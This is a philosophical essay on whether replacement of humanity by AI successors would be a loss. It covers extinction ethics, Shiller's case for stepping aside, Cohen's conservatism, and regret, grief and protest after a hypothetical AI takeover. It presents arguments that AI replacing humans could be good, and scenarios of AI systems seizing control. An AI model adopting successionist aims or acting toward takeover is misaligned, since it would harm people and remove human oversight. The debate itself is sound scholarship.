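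What would be lost depends on why replacement might be bad. It could harm the people alive when it happens, prevent future human lives, and leave human projects unfinished. It could also be bad because it would end humanity, which may be valuable in itself. Kind and happy successors might make up for only some of these losses.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres, the philosopher who rejects both of Silicon Valley's posthuman futures, has asked what would be bad about a superintelligence killing everyone. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, as people separate dying from being dead. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short, but they disagree about whether the state matters too.

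On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. If a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the species faded away over 120 years, there would be nothing bad about that on these views. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications, but thinks a violent extinction would be more terrible than we can imagine. It might cause a special kind of suffering, since people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

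On further-loss views, being extinct is bad, as well as going extinct. Derek Parfit thought a war killing 99% of people would be much closer in badness to peace than to a war killing everyone, because only killing everyone would destroy the whole human future. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The main difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them.

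Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue. David Benatar argues that if nobody exists, the absence of pain is still good, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad. Others point to the damage people do to the rest of nature. Most pro-extinctionists would still condemn a superintelligence that killed people, because they accept that going extinct that way would be dreadful.

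An equivalence theorist will ask how the successors come to power, however wonderful they will be. If they kill eight billion people, their later happiness does not benefit the dead, and if nobody suffers or dies early, there is no harm to make up for. A pro-extinctionist who agrees with Benatar should prefer an empty planet to one full of conscious successors, who could also suffer.

Further-loss theorists have to say which loss they mean. Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a constant population and hundred-year lifetimes, 500 trillion more people would live. Someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness would value 500 trillion equally happy AIs just as much. But those who see no value in adding happy people to the world can't count the extra successors as a gain.

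Successors could also complete our physics, look after our paintings and make moral choices. They could remember us, which matters to anyone who hopes to be remembered by later generations. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after ours.

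Samuel Scheffler lists things that would disappear with us and are harder to replace, including beautiful singing, graceful dancing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. The successors might have all of these, but a grandfather who wants his family's New Year party to continue wants his own family to keep holding it.

Torres also warns that people who agree we should avoid "human extinction" can mean different things by it. Nick Bostrom has defined "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By definitions like these, AIs could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. The definitions may be useful for some purposes, but the deaths would be just as bad, and what many people want to preserve might still be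 lost.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should arrange our own extinction once we can create beings with much better lives. Like Faggella with his "worthy successor", Shiller treats replacement as a choice, so his argument doesn't rely on its being inevitable.

He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of our own, so that they can fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He also assumes that we will find it comparatively easy to leave out our worst features. We grow old, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly because evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, not to live well, and our creations needn't share these flaws.

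Shiller's next argument starts from a principle that most people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves if this leaves future generations worse off by far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist. For example, it is wrong to cause severe global warming for the sake of our own wealth, although many of the people who suffer from it would never have been born if we had acted differently. Shiller argues from this to a principle that people may not have considered, that we should likewise greatly benefit future generations when we would have to give up comparatively little.

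Harming people may be worse than failing to benefit them, but that distinction often doesn't apply when our choice determines who will exist. In those cases we can't make any particular future person worse off, and can only choose between a group with worse lives and a different group with better ones. If we have a reason not to choose the worse lives, Shiller says, we have the same reason to choose the better ones.

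Humans need land, energy and raw materials, which could support artificial creatures with better lives instead. Shiller concludes that we should let the creatures have them. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that people could have artificial children or that each human generation could be smaller than the one before. The last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants for company. He says that doing this would be "the good and decent thing", but doesn't say that we have a strict duty to do it.

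He considers three objections:

- Our imperfections may make our lives better, because achievements require obstacles. Shiller replies that we could give our creations whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be an amazing coincidence if ours were already ideal.
- We could improve human beings instead. Shiller thinks it would probably be harder to repair our bodies and minds than to design new ones, and improved humans would still need a lot of food and space.
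- Human beings add to the diversity of the world. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than we do, and that we could keep small communities of humans if the species itself is worth preserving.

Shiller's argument is difficult to dismiss. Denying that machines can be conscious avoids his conclusion for now, but as he points out, it doesn't answer the moral question of what we should do if they can. However, his conclusion applies only if replacement requires comparatively little sacrifice from the people alive at the time. An unavoidable replacement might be violent or go against almost everyone's wishes, and his argument would not show that such a replacement was good.

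Something could be lost even if the successors' world would be better. Shiller, who agrees with Lenman about the timing of extinction, allows that a sceptic might say our value is not easily replaced. But he finds it hard to see what we have that our creations couldn't, apart from being products of nature, which he doesn't think is very important.

### Keeping David when you could have Eve

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. If he is right, a thing can be irreplaceable even if something else has all its qualities.

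*Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) explains this with a story about Michelangelo. He carves his statue of David from a unique material, then realises that he could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying David and reusing the material. If David mattered only for its beauty, he should go ahead. Cohen's view implies that he shouldn't, because we ought to value David as the particular thing it is.

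Cohen calls this kind of value "particular value" and distinguishes it from "personal value", which depends on a thing's relation to someone. A family might keep a shaky dining table because a much-loved relative built it, though no museum would want it. Cohen thinks both kinds give us reasons to preserve human beings, because they are valuable creatures and for the additional reason "that they are us". He wouldn't even want to get rid of all our bad features, because he thinks some are part of the package we cherish.

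This answers Shiller's challenge. Eve could have all of David's good qualities to a greater degree and still not be David. Similarly, humanity would be gone even if its successors were wiser, funnier and more loving than we are.

Cohen doesn't think we should preserve valuable things at any cost. Pugh and his co-authors give the example of a family with an old dog called Jessie. The family shouldn't put her down just because a friend offers them a livelier puppy, but it might be right to do so if she were very ill and in pain. Cohen thinks that even when we rightly replace something valuable, we should lament the loss.

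One worry is that Cohen's view is merely a bias towards whatever happens to exist. If the successors had been here first and someone proposed replacing them with us, Cohen would have to say that there was a reason to keep them. His reason would apply to any valuable beings, so he isn't claiming that humans are superior. It would also apply to the successors once they had replaced us. If a few surviving humans later destroyed them, that wouldn't simply reverse the original loss, because it would also destroy something valuable.

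It is less clear that mere existence is what matters. Pugh and his co-authors change the story so that Michelangelo has just finished Eve, without harming David, when he thinks of a still better statue that would require destroying Eve. This seems much less objectionable than destroying David, which people have admired for centuries. They infer that a thing's history often explains much of why destroying it seems wrong. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly says that people who want to bring about the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a value. Humanity has a very long history, so on this view too its end would be a loss, though perhaps a smaller one if the successors carried that history on.

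Travis Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) gives a different explanation. People become attached to things, and breaking these attachments is painful, so we have a reason to favour things that someone is attached to. This explains the dining table case. But if it were the only reason to preserve humanity, there would be nothing to regret if humanity became bored with itself and faded away contentedly. One might be just as sad to hear that Michelangelo's David was about to be crushed even if its owners had stopped caring about it.

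Frick distinguishes sustaining humanity for its own sake from sustaining it to maximise the number of happy lives. If humanity matters only as a way of producing happy lives, AIs might be a better way. But if we value humanity for its own sake, creating happy AIs is no substitute for sustaining it, just as having a second child is no substitute for looking after the first.

Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity would involve. *‘Humanity’*, a paper that takes up his question, suggests that most people don't think humanity is simply all the humans alive at a given time. It seems more like an organisation that can outlast its members, as a university can because new people keep joining. Perhaps AIs could join humanity in a similar way, if they grew up among us and took part in our lives. It is much harder to believe this of AIs that killed us and took our place.

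### Loyalty to one's own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends a preference for human beings in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams thinks we matter to ourselves but not from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks there is no such point of view. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent they are.

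Williams imagines aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the universe would be better off without us, and he asks whether we should help them. He suspects that philosophers who care only about qualities like intelligence would have trouble explaining why we shouldn't. He compares people who resist the aliens to a cultural group that resists absorption by a more powerful one. The people resisting the aliens act out of "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species", which he thinks is an ethical idea we already have.

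Nina Panickssery makes a more personal case in "Why I Am Not a Successionist". She prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She doesn't think that everyone ought to prefer her family to their own, and she doubts that an impartial theory of value could justify a special place for creatures like her. But she expects that most people also want humanity to continue, so they can cooperate to bring that about.

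Panickssery says this preference is biologically hardwired. One reader objected that he also has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he tries hard to suppress. So biology alone can't justify a preference. But we have good reasons to suppress the desire to hurt our opponents, and it isn't obvious that we have similar reasons to stop loving our families or hoping that humanity survives.

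The most common objection is that all this is speciesism. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Peter Singer's definition of speciesism as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Singer and other critics think comparable interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. In response to Williams's aliens, Singer says that if a fair and well-informed judge found that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject our tribal instincts and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

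Julian Savulescu argues that species membership is as arbitrary as race or sex. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon, we probably wouldn't care very much, so biology doesn't seem to be what matters to us. Grau replies that Williams means "human" in the everyday sense, not the scientific one, and that our silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense. This is a good reply, but it also helps people who want us to regard AIs as our children. If silicon neighbours can be human because they share our lives, some successors might be human too.

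Another problem is that some group loyalties are unacceptable. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes a man who can save either one person drowning on the right of a pier or two drowning on the left. He may be allowed to save the one because they are brothers, but not because they are the same race. So defenders of loyalty to humanity need to explain why it is more like loyalty to a brother than loyalty to a race. Williams points out that racists usually invent reasons for their prejudice, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. But a prejudice doesn't become acceptable just because nobody tries to defend it, and Williams himself allows that this difference doesn't prove that preferring humans isn't a prejudice.

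Williams also doubts that we can make sense of the impartial judge. He thinks that anyone who took on all the suffering in the world would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu answer that the judge would take on the happiness too. Grau doubts that this would be much consolation. Even if Grau is right, we can often tell that one outcome is better than another without feeling everyone's pain. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, makes the related point that people can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important than other animals.

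The charge of speciesism is strongest when people use loyalty to decide whom to help. If a human and an equally sensitive AI are both in agony, it is hard to see why the human's agony should count for more. But a person can give both equal weight and still think the end of humanity would be a loss, and she might mourn the extinction of gorillas too. Cohen's argument from particular value doesn't favour our species over other valuable ones, so the charge hardly affects it. The charge is a much bigger problem for the additional reason to mourn humanity, which is that humans are us.

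That additional reason may be a reason only for us. A successor who learned about humanity's end might see that it was sad without missing us, much as you might feel about the death of my grandmother, whom you never met.

### A better world with no people in it

Suppose that in 2060 everyone freely decides to have artificial children instead of human ones. The last human dies peacefully in 2170, aged 110, with her artificial grandchildren around her. The successors are conscious, healthier than we are and kinder to each other. They keep the museums open, complete our physics and put on good productions of Shakespeare.

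Nobody dies early in this scenario, and the successors more than make up for the missing human lives, so an equivalence theorist would find nothing bad in it. But the human way of living will have ended. There will never again be a human child learning to walk, or two old friends who have been having the same argument since school, though the successors may have something similar or better.

Suppose the lives and projects of the next ten thousand years would be worth 100 if humanity continued alone and 150 if the successors replaced us. Suppose also that humanity's survival would be worth another 20 for its own sake.

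| Future | Lives and projects | Survival of humanity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues alone | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Successors replace humanity | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Successors and some humans share the world | 145 | 20 | 165 |

Replacement is an improvement of 30 over humanity continuing alone. It still involves a loss of 20, which the gain of 50 outweighs. If the survival of humanity were worth 60 instead, replacement would make the world worse, and the numbers can't tell us which figure is right. (Cohen might also object to adding up the values like this, since he thinks we sometimes have reason to keep the less valuable thing.)

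We can check whether we think anything is lost by comparing the third future with replacement. Lives and projects are slightly worse in the third future, because humans use resources less efficiently. Someone who prefers it anyway must think that the survival of humanity is worth something. Shiller could accept this, since he is willing to keep small communities of humans if the species has value in itself, but he would say that a few people are enough.

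A few people might be enough to preserve the species, but humanity would still lose control of its future if the successors made all the important decisions. Cohen's reasoning could also apply to human self-government, since it already exists, has a long history, and matters to many people. People might reasonably regret its end even if the successors governed better.

If you swap a ten-pound note for a twenty, you have nothing to regret, because you only wanted the ten for what it could buy, and the twenty buys that and more. But something is lost when the grandchildren of the last speakers of a small language grow up speaking a bigger one. They may have better schools and better jobs, and they may be right not to want to go back. Even so, nobody can tell the old jokes any more, and the better schools and jobs don't bring them back.

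Whether successors as good as us or better could make up for the end of humanity depends on whether people are valuable only for the happiness and achievements they add to the world. Shiller's argument works best if they are. Hardly anyone thinks of their own friends this way, and it would be odd, though not contradictory, if humanity as a whole were replaceable when none of the people we love are. A defender of replacement could say that people are irreplaceable to those who love them, and that once the last human has died peacefully, nobody is left to miss anyone.

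If replacement is unavoidable, nobody has to decide whether the successors' better lives outweigh the end of humanity, so Cohen's bias towards keeping what exists has no decision to influence. But he thought we should lament the loss of something valuable even when it was right to replace it, so he could hardly object to lamenting the loss when nobody had a choice.

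## Regret and grief over what nobody could prevent

People can respond to a loss with regret, disappointment or grief. These feelings involve different thoughts, so the belief that nobody could have prevented the loss may undermine one of them without affecting the others.

Regret seems the most vulnerable, because it involves thinking about what might have been. In his essay "Moral Luck", reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, Bernard Williams says that the thought at the heart of regret is something like "how much better if it had been otherwise". To regret something, a person needs some idea of how it might have been different and must realise that this would have been better. But she needn't think that anyone could have made it different. For example, a farmer can regret that it didn't rain in June.

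A later paper on this idea, *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret*, argues that we can regret what happened even if we can't see how anyone could in practice have brought about something better, as long as we can picture something better without wild speculation. Otherwise, "dismay" may be a more accurate word. An unavoidable replacement is easy to regret by this standard, because anyone who lived before it can remember human beings running their own affairs.

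The paper also suggests that regret requires some personal involvement. It sounds strained to say that we regret the Black Death, however much we pity its victims, because we didn't cause it, suffer from it or see it. People who lived through the replacement of humanity would be personally involved, so they could naturally say that they regretted it.

### The driver and the developer

Williams calls the regret people feel about their own actions "agent-regret." His example is a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. People will try to comfort him by telling him it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too readily. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* points out that it is odd to tell such a person he shouldn't feel agent-regret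 and then think less of him if he doesn't.

Agent-regret also leads people to try to make amends. Williams tests for it by imagining that an insurance company has already paid the victim. If the payment settles the person's unease, he regards the damage as a loss that somebody had to bear rather than as something he did. We could test an AI developer the same way by supposing that a fund gives everyone a generous pension after the takeover. If she still feels that she must do something for the people who have lost control over their lives, she feels agent-regret.

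Whether she ought to feel something worse depends on what she knew. If she tested her work carefully and couldn't have foreseen that it would contribute to a takeover, she is like the lorry driver. If she knew the danger and ignored it, she has reason to feel guilty. A customer who paid for a chatbot every month is a harder case. Williams allows agent-regret over actions in which people regard themselves as participants, so the customer might feel a little of it, but years of anguish over a subscription would be what Williams calls "irrational and self-punitive excess". A shepherd who never used AI can regret the replacement only as its victim or witness.

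Inevitability causes a problem for agent-regret that it doesn't cause for regret in general. Williams describes people like the driver as wishing they had done something that was in their power and would have changed the outcome. *Reasons for Regret* goes further and argues, against Williams, that the thought involved in agent-regret is "how much better if I had done otherwise". But suppose Ines, who runs one of the five companies able to build superintelligence, stays in the race, and her system takes control a week before a rival's equally indifferent system would have. If she had done otherwise, things would have been hardly any better.

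Suppose the lorry driver learns that a second lorry was so close that it would have hit the child a moment later if his had missed. He may find some comfort in this, but we would hardly expect him to start feeling like a spectator, because he still killed the child. Agent-regret therefore seems to depend partly on what people do, and not only on the difference their actions make. Ines can wish that she hadn't been the one to end human control, even if someone else would have ended it the following week.

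Ines can regret both the replacement and her part in it, just as the driver can be appalled both that the child is dead and that he killed her. One might object that regretting her own part is self-centred, because she should be concerned with the people the disaster affected. That would be true if she felt nothing else.

### Regretting the right choice, and not regretting the wrong one

Ines might say she stayed in the race because her rivals were more reckless. Even if she was right to stay, she may have something to regret. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* retells a story by Williams in which soldiers offer an explorer called Jim a choice between killing one innocent hostage himself and letting them kill twenty. If Jim shoots the one, he may always believe he chose correctly and still be haunted by it. He thinks it would have been better if he had never faced the choice. The paper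 suggests calling this feeling "compunction" and says he would probably resent the soldiers too.

Ines could feel this kind of compunction if her rivals really left her no better option. But Jim didn't help the soldiers take the hostages, so if Ines helped to start the race, comparing her to him understates her responsibility.

Williams also describes people whose success changes what they can regret. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons people with pressing claims on him to devote his life to art. Williams thinks that only success could justify the painter's choice to himself. If he turns out to have no talent, he gave up everything for an empty hope, and he will regret the decision itself. If an injury stops him from painting again, he will never know whether he was wrong. And if he becomes a great painter, his success will be so much a part of his life that he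 can't, at the deepest level, wish he had chosen differently.

Some developers are making a similar bet. A developer who builds successors in the hope that they will care for people will probably regret it bitterly if the successors turn out to be indifferent, but may look back on it as the best thing she ever did if they turn out to be kind. Williams adds that the painter's success may not justify him to the people he abandoned, who can still reproach him. Similarly, even if the developer is happy with the outcome, people who never wanted successors may still have something to regret.

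People born after the replacement can't feel agent-regret about it, because they did nothing to bring it about. They may also owe their lives to it, since such an upheaval would affect who met whom and which children they had. R. M. Adams noted that he would not have existed without the First World War, during which his parents met. R. Jay Wallace argues that it is hard to be wholeheartedly glad of one's existence while regretting the evils it depended on.

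*The 'constitutive thought' of regret* discusses a more ordinary case. Mark is happily married to Margaret, whom he would never have married if his first wife, Mary, hadn't died. When he thinks of Mary, he wishes she had lived, and when he thinks of Margaret, he is glad things turned out as they did. He may be unable to say which life would have been better overall. A girl born in 2060, twenty years after the successors took over, could be in the same position. If she says she is glad the takeover happened, she may mean only that she is glad to be alive.

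### Regret and disappointment

In *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions* (1998), the psychologists Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues expected people to feel regret when they think about how they could have acted differently, and disappointment when they think about how circumstances could have been different.

In their first study, 65 students at the University of Amsterdam described an event they intensely regretted, and another 65 described one that had intensely disappointed them. All of them then completed four sentences beginning "If only" to say what would have led to a better ending. The student's own behaviour came to mind first for 68% of the regretted events, but for only 40% of the disappointing ones. Both groups felt equally bad about the events overall.

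This doesn't show that the thoughts produced the feelings. In two further studies, the researchers therefore gave everyone the same story and told half of them to imagine different choices and the other half to imagine different circumstances. In one story, you miss the bus for a day trip after a late night in a bar, a forgotten alarm, a broken cash machine, a puncture and a tram held up by protesters. In the other, you buy a cheap video recorder that breaks down just after the warranty ends. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were as follows:

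| Story and feeling | After imagining different choices | After imagining different circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bus: regret | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Missed bus: disappointment | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Broken recorder: regret | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Broken recorder: disappointment | 7.4 | 8.5 |

People felt more regret than disappointment when they thought about their choices, and the reverse when they thought about circumstances. In the bus story, though, only regret changed. Regret also remained fairly high when people thought about circumstances, perhaps because both stories contained many bad decisions to remember.

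The later review *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reports how regret feels different from disappointment. People who remembered a regret were more inclined to kick themselves and to want a second chance, while those who remembered a disappointment felt more powerless and more inclined to turn away. The review also cites a study by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec in which fewer than 5% of the biggest regrets people recalled concerned outcomes due to circumstances beyond their control.

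*Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) challenges the idea that regret requires a free choice, which would imply that people who had no part in an unavoidable replacement would seldom regret it. In two experiments with 336 people each, participants read about a woman making an important career decision. She either chose freely or was forced by circumstances to go against her wishes, and things then turned out well or badly. Participants judged that she would strongly regret a free choice only if it turned out badly, but would strongly regret a forced choice even if it turned out well.

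Those experiments measured what people expected a fictional character to feel, which may not be what they would feel themselves. The woman also had to give up something she wanted, so "regret" may have been the closest available word for her sense of loss. But that loss also makes the results relevant to replacement, because people who reluctantly hand their affairs over to AI for lack of a real alternative may still regret what they gave up, even if the AI manages those affairs well.

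Disappointment has a different weakness. Zeelenberg and colleagues reason, without having tested it, that an outcome known in advance can't disappoint anyone because it matches what they expected. Draper's principle ties severe disappointment to a benefit that was likely, so it would also give people who never had a real chance of keeping control no grounds for severe disappointment. A man who has been sure for twenty years that AI will replace humanity might therefore feel no disappointment when it does. He could still have reason to be sad, just as the children of a woman who dies at 98 after a long illness are rarely disappointed but still grieve.

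Disappointment may also lead people to believe that an outcome was inevitable. Tykocinski (2001), in *I never had a chance*, calls this "retroactive pessimism". In one study, participants imagined a disappointing outcome and then judged how likely a better one had been. In another, people estimated the candidates' chances in an Israeli election for prime minister before and after the result. Tykocinski concludes that people sometimes make bad news easier to bear by deciding afterwards that it was almost bound to happen. Survivors of a takeover who said that nobody could have stopped it might be right, but their confidence would be poor evidence that they were.

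The choice of words can affect how other people assign responsibility. Participants in the experiments in *Deriving meaning from others' emotions* attributed more control over events to a friend who expressed regret. So if the head of an AI company says she regrets the end of human control, listeners may think she is admitting a part in it, whereas if she says only that she is disappointed, they may see her as another victim.

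### What grief is about

To regret something is to compare it with something better, but people can be sad without making that comparison. Descartes used the word "regret" for a bitter sadness at the memory of good things that are gone for ever. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* gives the example of someone who remembers a childhood picnic with her grandparents and is sad because it was good and it is over. She doesn't wish that the picnic had gone differently, and she may not even wish that it had lasted, since she would then have had to remain a child.

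Sadness that something good has ended doesn't depend on believing that things could have gone otherwise, so learning that the loss was inevitable need not weaken it. A woman can be sad that a picnic is over even though she always knew it had to end. People could feel the same about the centuries when humans ran the world, even if they accepted that those centuries had to end.

Grief is usually more disruptive than regret. In *Grief: A Philosophical Guide*, Michael Cholbi argues that we grieve for those in whom we have invested our "practical identities", meaning our sense of who we are and what we are trying to do. He uses this idea to explain why we don't grieve for the thousands of strangers who die every day. A widow has lost a man she loved and also has to work out what her life is about without him. On Cholbi's view, her grief is about how his death has changed their relationship.

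On this account, there can be reason to grieve a death that nobody could have prevented. If a man dies of an incurable disease, his widow has lost as much as she would have if a careless doctor had let him die. She may be angrier at the careless doctor, and she will have more to regret, but it would be strange to tell her that she has less reason to grieve because the disease was incurable.

Cholbi's account easily covers the deaths in a violent replacement. It is less clear whether people can grieve for humanity, because hardly anyone has a relationship with humanity like the one they have with a spouse. But some people's sense of who they are depends on humanity. A history teacher may think of herself as passing something on to people who will pass it on in turn. A trade unionist may have spent forty years trying to give workers more say in how they live. If AI systems take over all important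 decisions, both will have to ask what their work was for. Their neighbour, who cares about his garden and his dogs, may not face that question. On Cholbi's view, the replacement could give the teacher and the trade unionist a reason to grieve that the neighbour lacks, although all three could recognise it as a loss.

### Whether the reasons run out

Grief usually fades, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. In "Do Reasons Expire?" (2018), Berislav Marušić describes how his grief for his mother subsided within weeks. His reason for grieving was that she had died, and that had not changed. He asks how it could be right to grieve less if the reason was as good as ever.

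One answer is that grief helps people recover, so it can stop once they have recovered. Marušić finds this unsatisfying because a grieving son is thinking about his mother, not his own recovery, and his recovery doesn't make her death matter any less. Cholbi's account offers a better answer. If grief is about a relationship that has changed, a person may have less to grieve over as he finds a new way of relating to the dead. Marušić could reply that he was grieving for his mother, not for their relationship, and many mourners would probably agree.

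Dan Moller raises a related worry in "Love and Death" (2007). He discusses psychological research which found that most people recover from the death of a husband or wife much faster than one would expect. Moller thinks there is something to regret in this apparent good news, because it suggests that we matter less to one another than we had supposed and means that people soon stop seeing clearly what they have lost.

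Widows and widowers often become cheerful again, and few of us would conclude that their marriages were worth little. Suppose a survey finds that people are as cheerful in 2042, two years after losing control to AI, as they were in 2038. This would show that people can adapt to the loss, which is a good reason to be less afraid of it. But it wouldn't measure the size of the loss, so someone who favours acceptance couldn't conclude from it that people hadn't lost much.

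Grief can therefore fade while the reason to grieve remains. People don't have to keep grieving for as long as they have a reason to, just as someone with excellent reasons to admire every painting in a gallery doesn't have to stay and admire them all.

### Grieving early, and for everyone

Most people who now grieve over replacement are grieving over something that hasn't happened. Fear fits a loss that is still to come, but grief can fit too, because people can lose something as soon as they learn what is coming. A daughter who learns that her father has six months to live often begins to grieve at once, and she can already no longer look forward to his meeting her children. In the same way, a couple who become convinced that people will soon have no say in the future have already lost the future they were planning for.

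Grieving before a loss is riskier than grieving after it, because the loss may never come. A soldier's wife might be so sure he will die that she mourns him, recovers and builds a life without him before he comes home. People who finish grieving for human control while they can still keep it might make a similar mistake. If they think there is a 30% chance of avoiding replacement, they have good reason to be afraid but not yet to grieve.

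If humanity is going to die out, people can only grieve for it in advance. Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, begins *Imagining the End* (2022) with a remark he heard at an academic talk about ecological catastrophe. Someone in the audience said that we will not be missed, and people laughed. Lear thinks the joke helps people avoid mourning by encouraging them to see humanity as a pest the planet would be better off without, so that they needn't think about all the good that would disappear with it.

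The remark could mean that nobody will be left to miss us, which would be true of any extinction that left no minds behind, however wonderful the creatures that died. It could also mean that we don't deserve to be missed, which is a harsh judgement on everyone who has ever lived, including young children. The joke makes the second claim sound as obvious as the first. But if a hermit dies and nobody notices, nobody misses him, and he may still have been a good man.

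Replacement by AI differs from Lear's catastrophe because the successors might be able to miss us. If they did, they would be responding to a loss that already existed. The loss would be the same if they couldn't miss anything, and their inability to do so would be a further reason for sadness.

### Whether "you ought to grieve" implies "you can"

Some people will feel nothing about the end of humanity, however much they think about it. If someone tells them they ought to grieve, is it a valid objection that they can't?

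Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, hold that people ought to do something only if it is feasible for them, meaning roughly that they would probably succeed if they tried. They apply the same rule to attitudes. For instance, a creature that lacks the concepts needed to understand a claim has no duty to believe it. A two-year-old who has no idea what humanity is therefore can't have a duty to grieve for it.

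Brennan and Southwood distinguish whether an attitude is feasible from whether the action it concerns was feasible. They discuss a man who knows that he should clear broken glass from a path where children play barefoot. Some of the children tie him to a tree, so he can't clear the glass, and a child cuts his foot. The man had no duty to clear the glass while he was tied up. Yet he may deeply regret that he didn't prevent the injury, and "ought implies can" doesn't rule this out, because he is able to feel regret even though he was unable to act.

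They also explain why feasibility matters less to attitudes than to actions. Choosing one action means giving up another, so it makes sense to compare an action with the available alternatives. Attitudes don't usually compete in this way. A listener can love Schubert's string quintet without first asking whether Debussy's quartet is better, and can love both. If they are right, people deciding how to feel about replacement can consider what has been lost and respond to that, without first listing the outcomes that were still possible.

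Vranas agrees that a duty to have a feeling requires the ability to have it. In his example, Pauline wins a million dollars and spends it on a château for her nephew, who cannot feel gratitude because of an irreversible biochemical imbalance. Vranas concludes that the nephew has no obligation to feel grateful. He thinks his version of the principle also explains why people normally have no obligations to feel things.

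"You ought to be grateful" is false of the nephew if it states a duty, but Pauline's generosity still merits his gratitude. Similarly, the end of humanity could merit grief even from someone who can't feel any.

Few people are as limited as the nephew, though. A man who feels nothing on the day of his brother's funeral may begin to grieve months later, when he clears out his brother's flat. Cholbi thinks we do have a duty to ourselves to grieve, because grief can teach us who we are and what we care about. "Ought implies can" allows such a duty if people can eventually bring themselves to grieve, for example by looking at old photographs or talking to others who knew the dead.

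Even those who will never feel anything can act as the occasion requires. The nephew can't feel grateful to Pauline, but he can write her a letter of thanks and invite her to stay.

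## Protest when prevention is impossible

Suppose nobody can now stop AI from taking control, but a retired teacher called Marta still stands outside Ines's company every Friday with a placard. Ines tells her, truthfully, that it won't make any difference. If the only point of protest is to make people change what they do, Marta's protest is pointless.

*Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill 1991, first published in 1979) describes two common reactions to protests like Marta's. Some people admire anyone who refuses to stand by in silence, whatever the results. Others think it foolish to take risks that help nobody, and suspect the protester of wanting to look morally pure. Hill finds the reasoning behind the second reaction easy to understand, since it judges acts by their probable consequences. Marta's admirers have to explain what point her protest could have apart from its consequences.

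### Self-respect

At the turn of the twentieth century, Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois disagreed about whether Black Americans should protest against wrongs they could not put right. Boxill (1976), in *Self-Respect and Protest*, explains that their dispute was not about whether protest worked. Washington thought that people who could take no decisive steps against a wrong should stay silent and wait for an opportunity. He considered continued complaint servile because it relied on other people's sympathy. Du Bois denied that protest was an appeal for sympathy. He thought that people who never openly expressed their outrage would eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against injustice.

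Boxill sides with Du Bois. He argues that people have reason to protest both to show that they respect themselves and to know that they do. A man who always keeps quiet may wonder whether he is being prudent or has come to believe that he deserves no better. Speaking up gives him some evidence that he respects himself, even if nobody listens. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) argues similarly that oppression can make people doubt their equal moral status, and that fighting back affirms it even when there is no prospect of justice.

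Marta may have a reason of this kind if the company treats her wishes about the future as irrelevant. But Boxill's argument is about people whom others have wronged. If AI took control through events that were nobody's fault, Marta would have suffered a misfortune, but nobody would have treated her as an inferior, so she wouldn't lose her self-respect by failing to protest.

### Refusing to go along

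According to Flanigan's (2023) paper on futile resistance, Hill defends symbolic protest by arguing that we have a duty to dissociate ourselves from evil. Such a protest is commendable for the values it expresses, not the results it aims at.

Adams (1997), in *Symbolic Value*, considers Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor who gave the Hitler salute while secretly working against the Nazis. Adams allows that Bonhoeffer's secret opposition may have been heroic, but he thinks it would also have been admirable to refuse the salute, even if that meant martyrdom. He bases this judgement on the conviction that Nazism was a great evil, not on a belief that refusing would have done much good.

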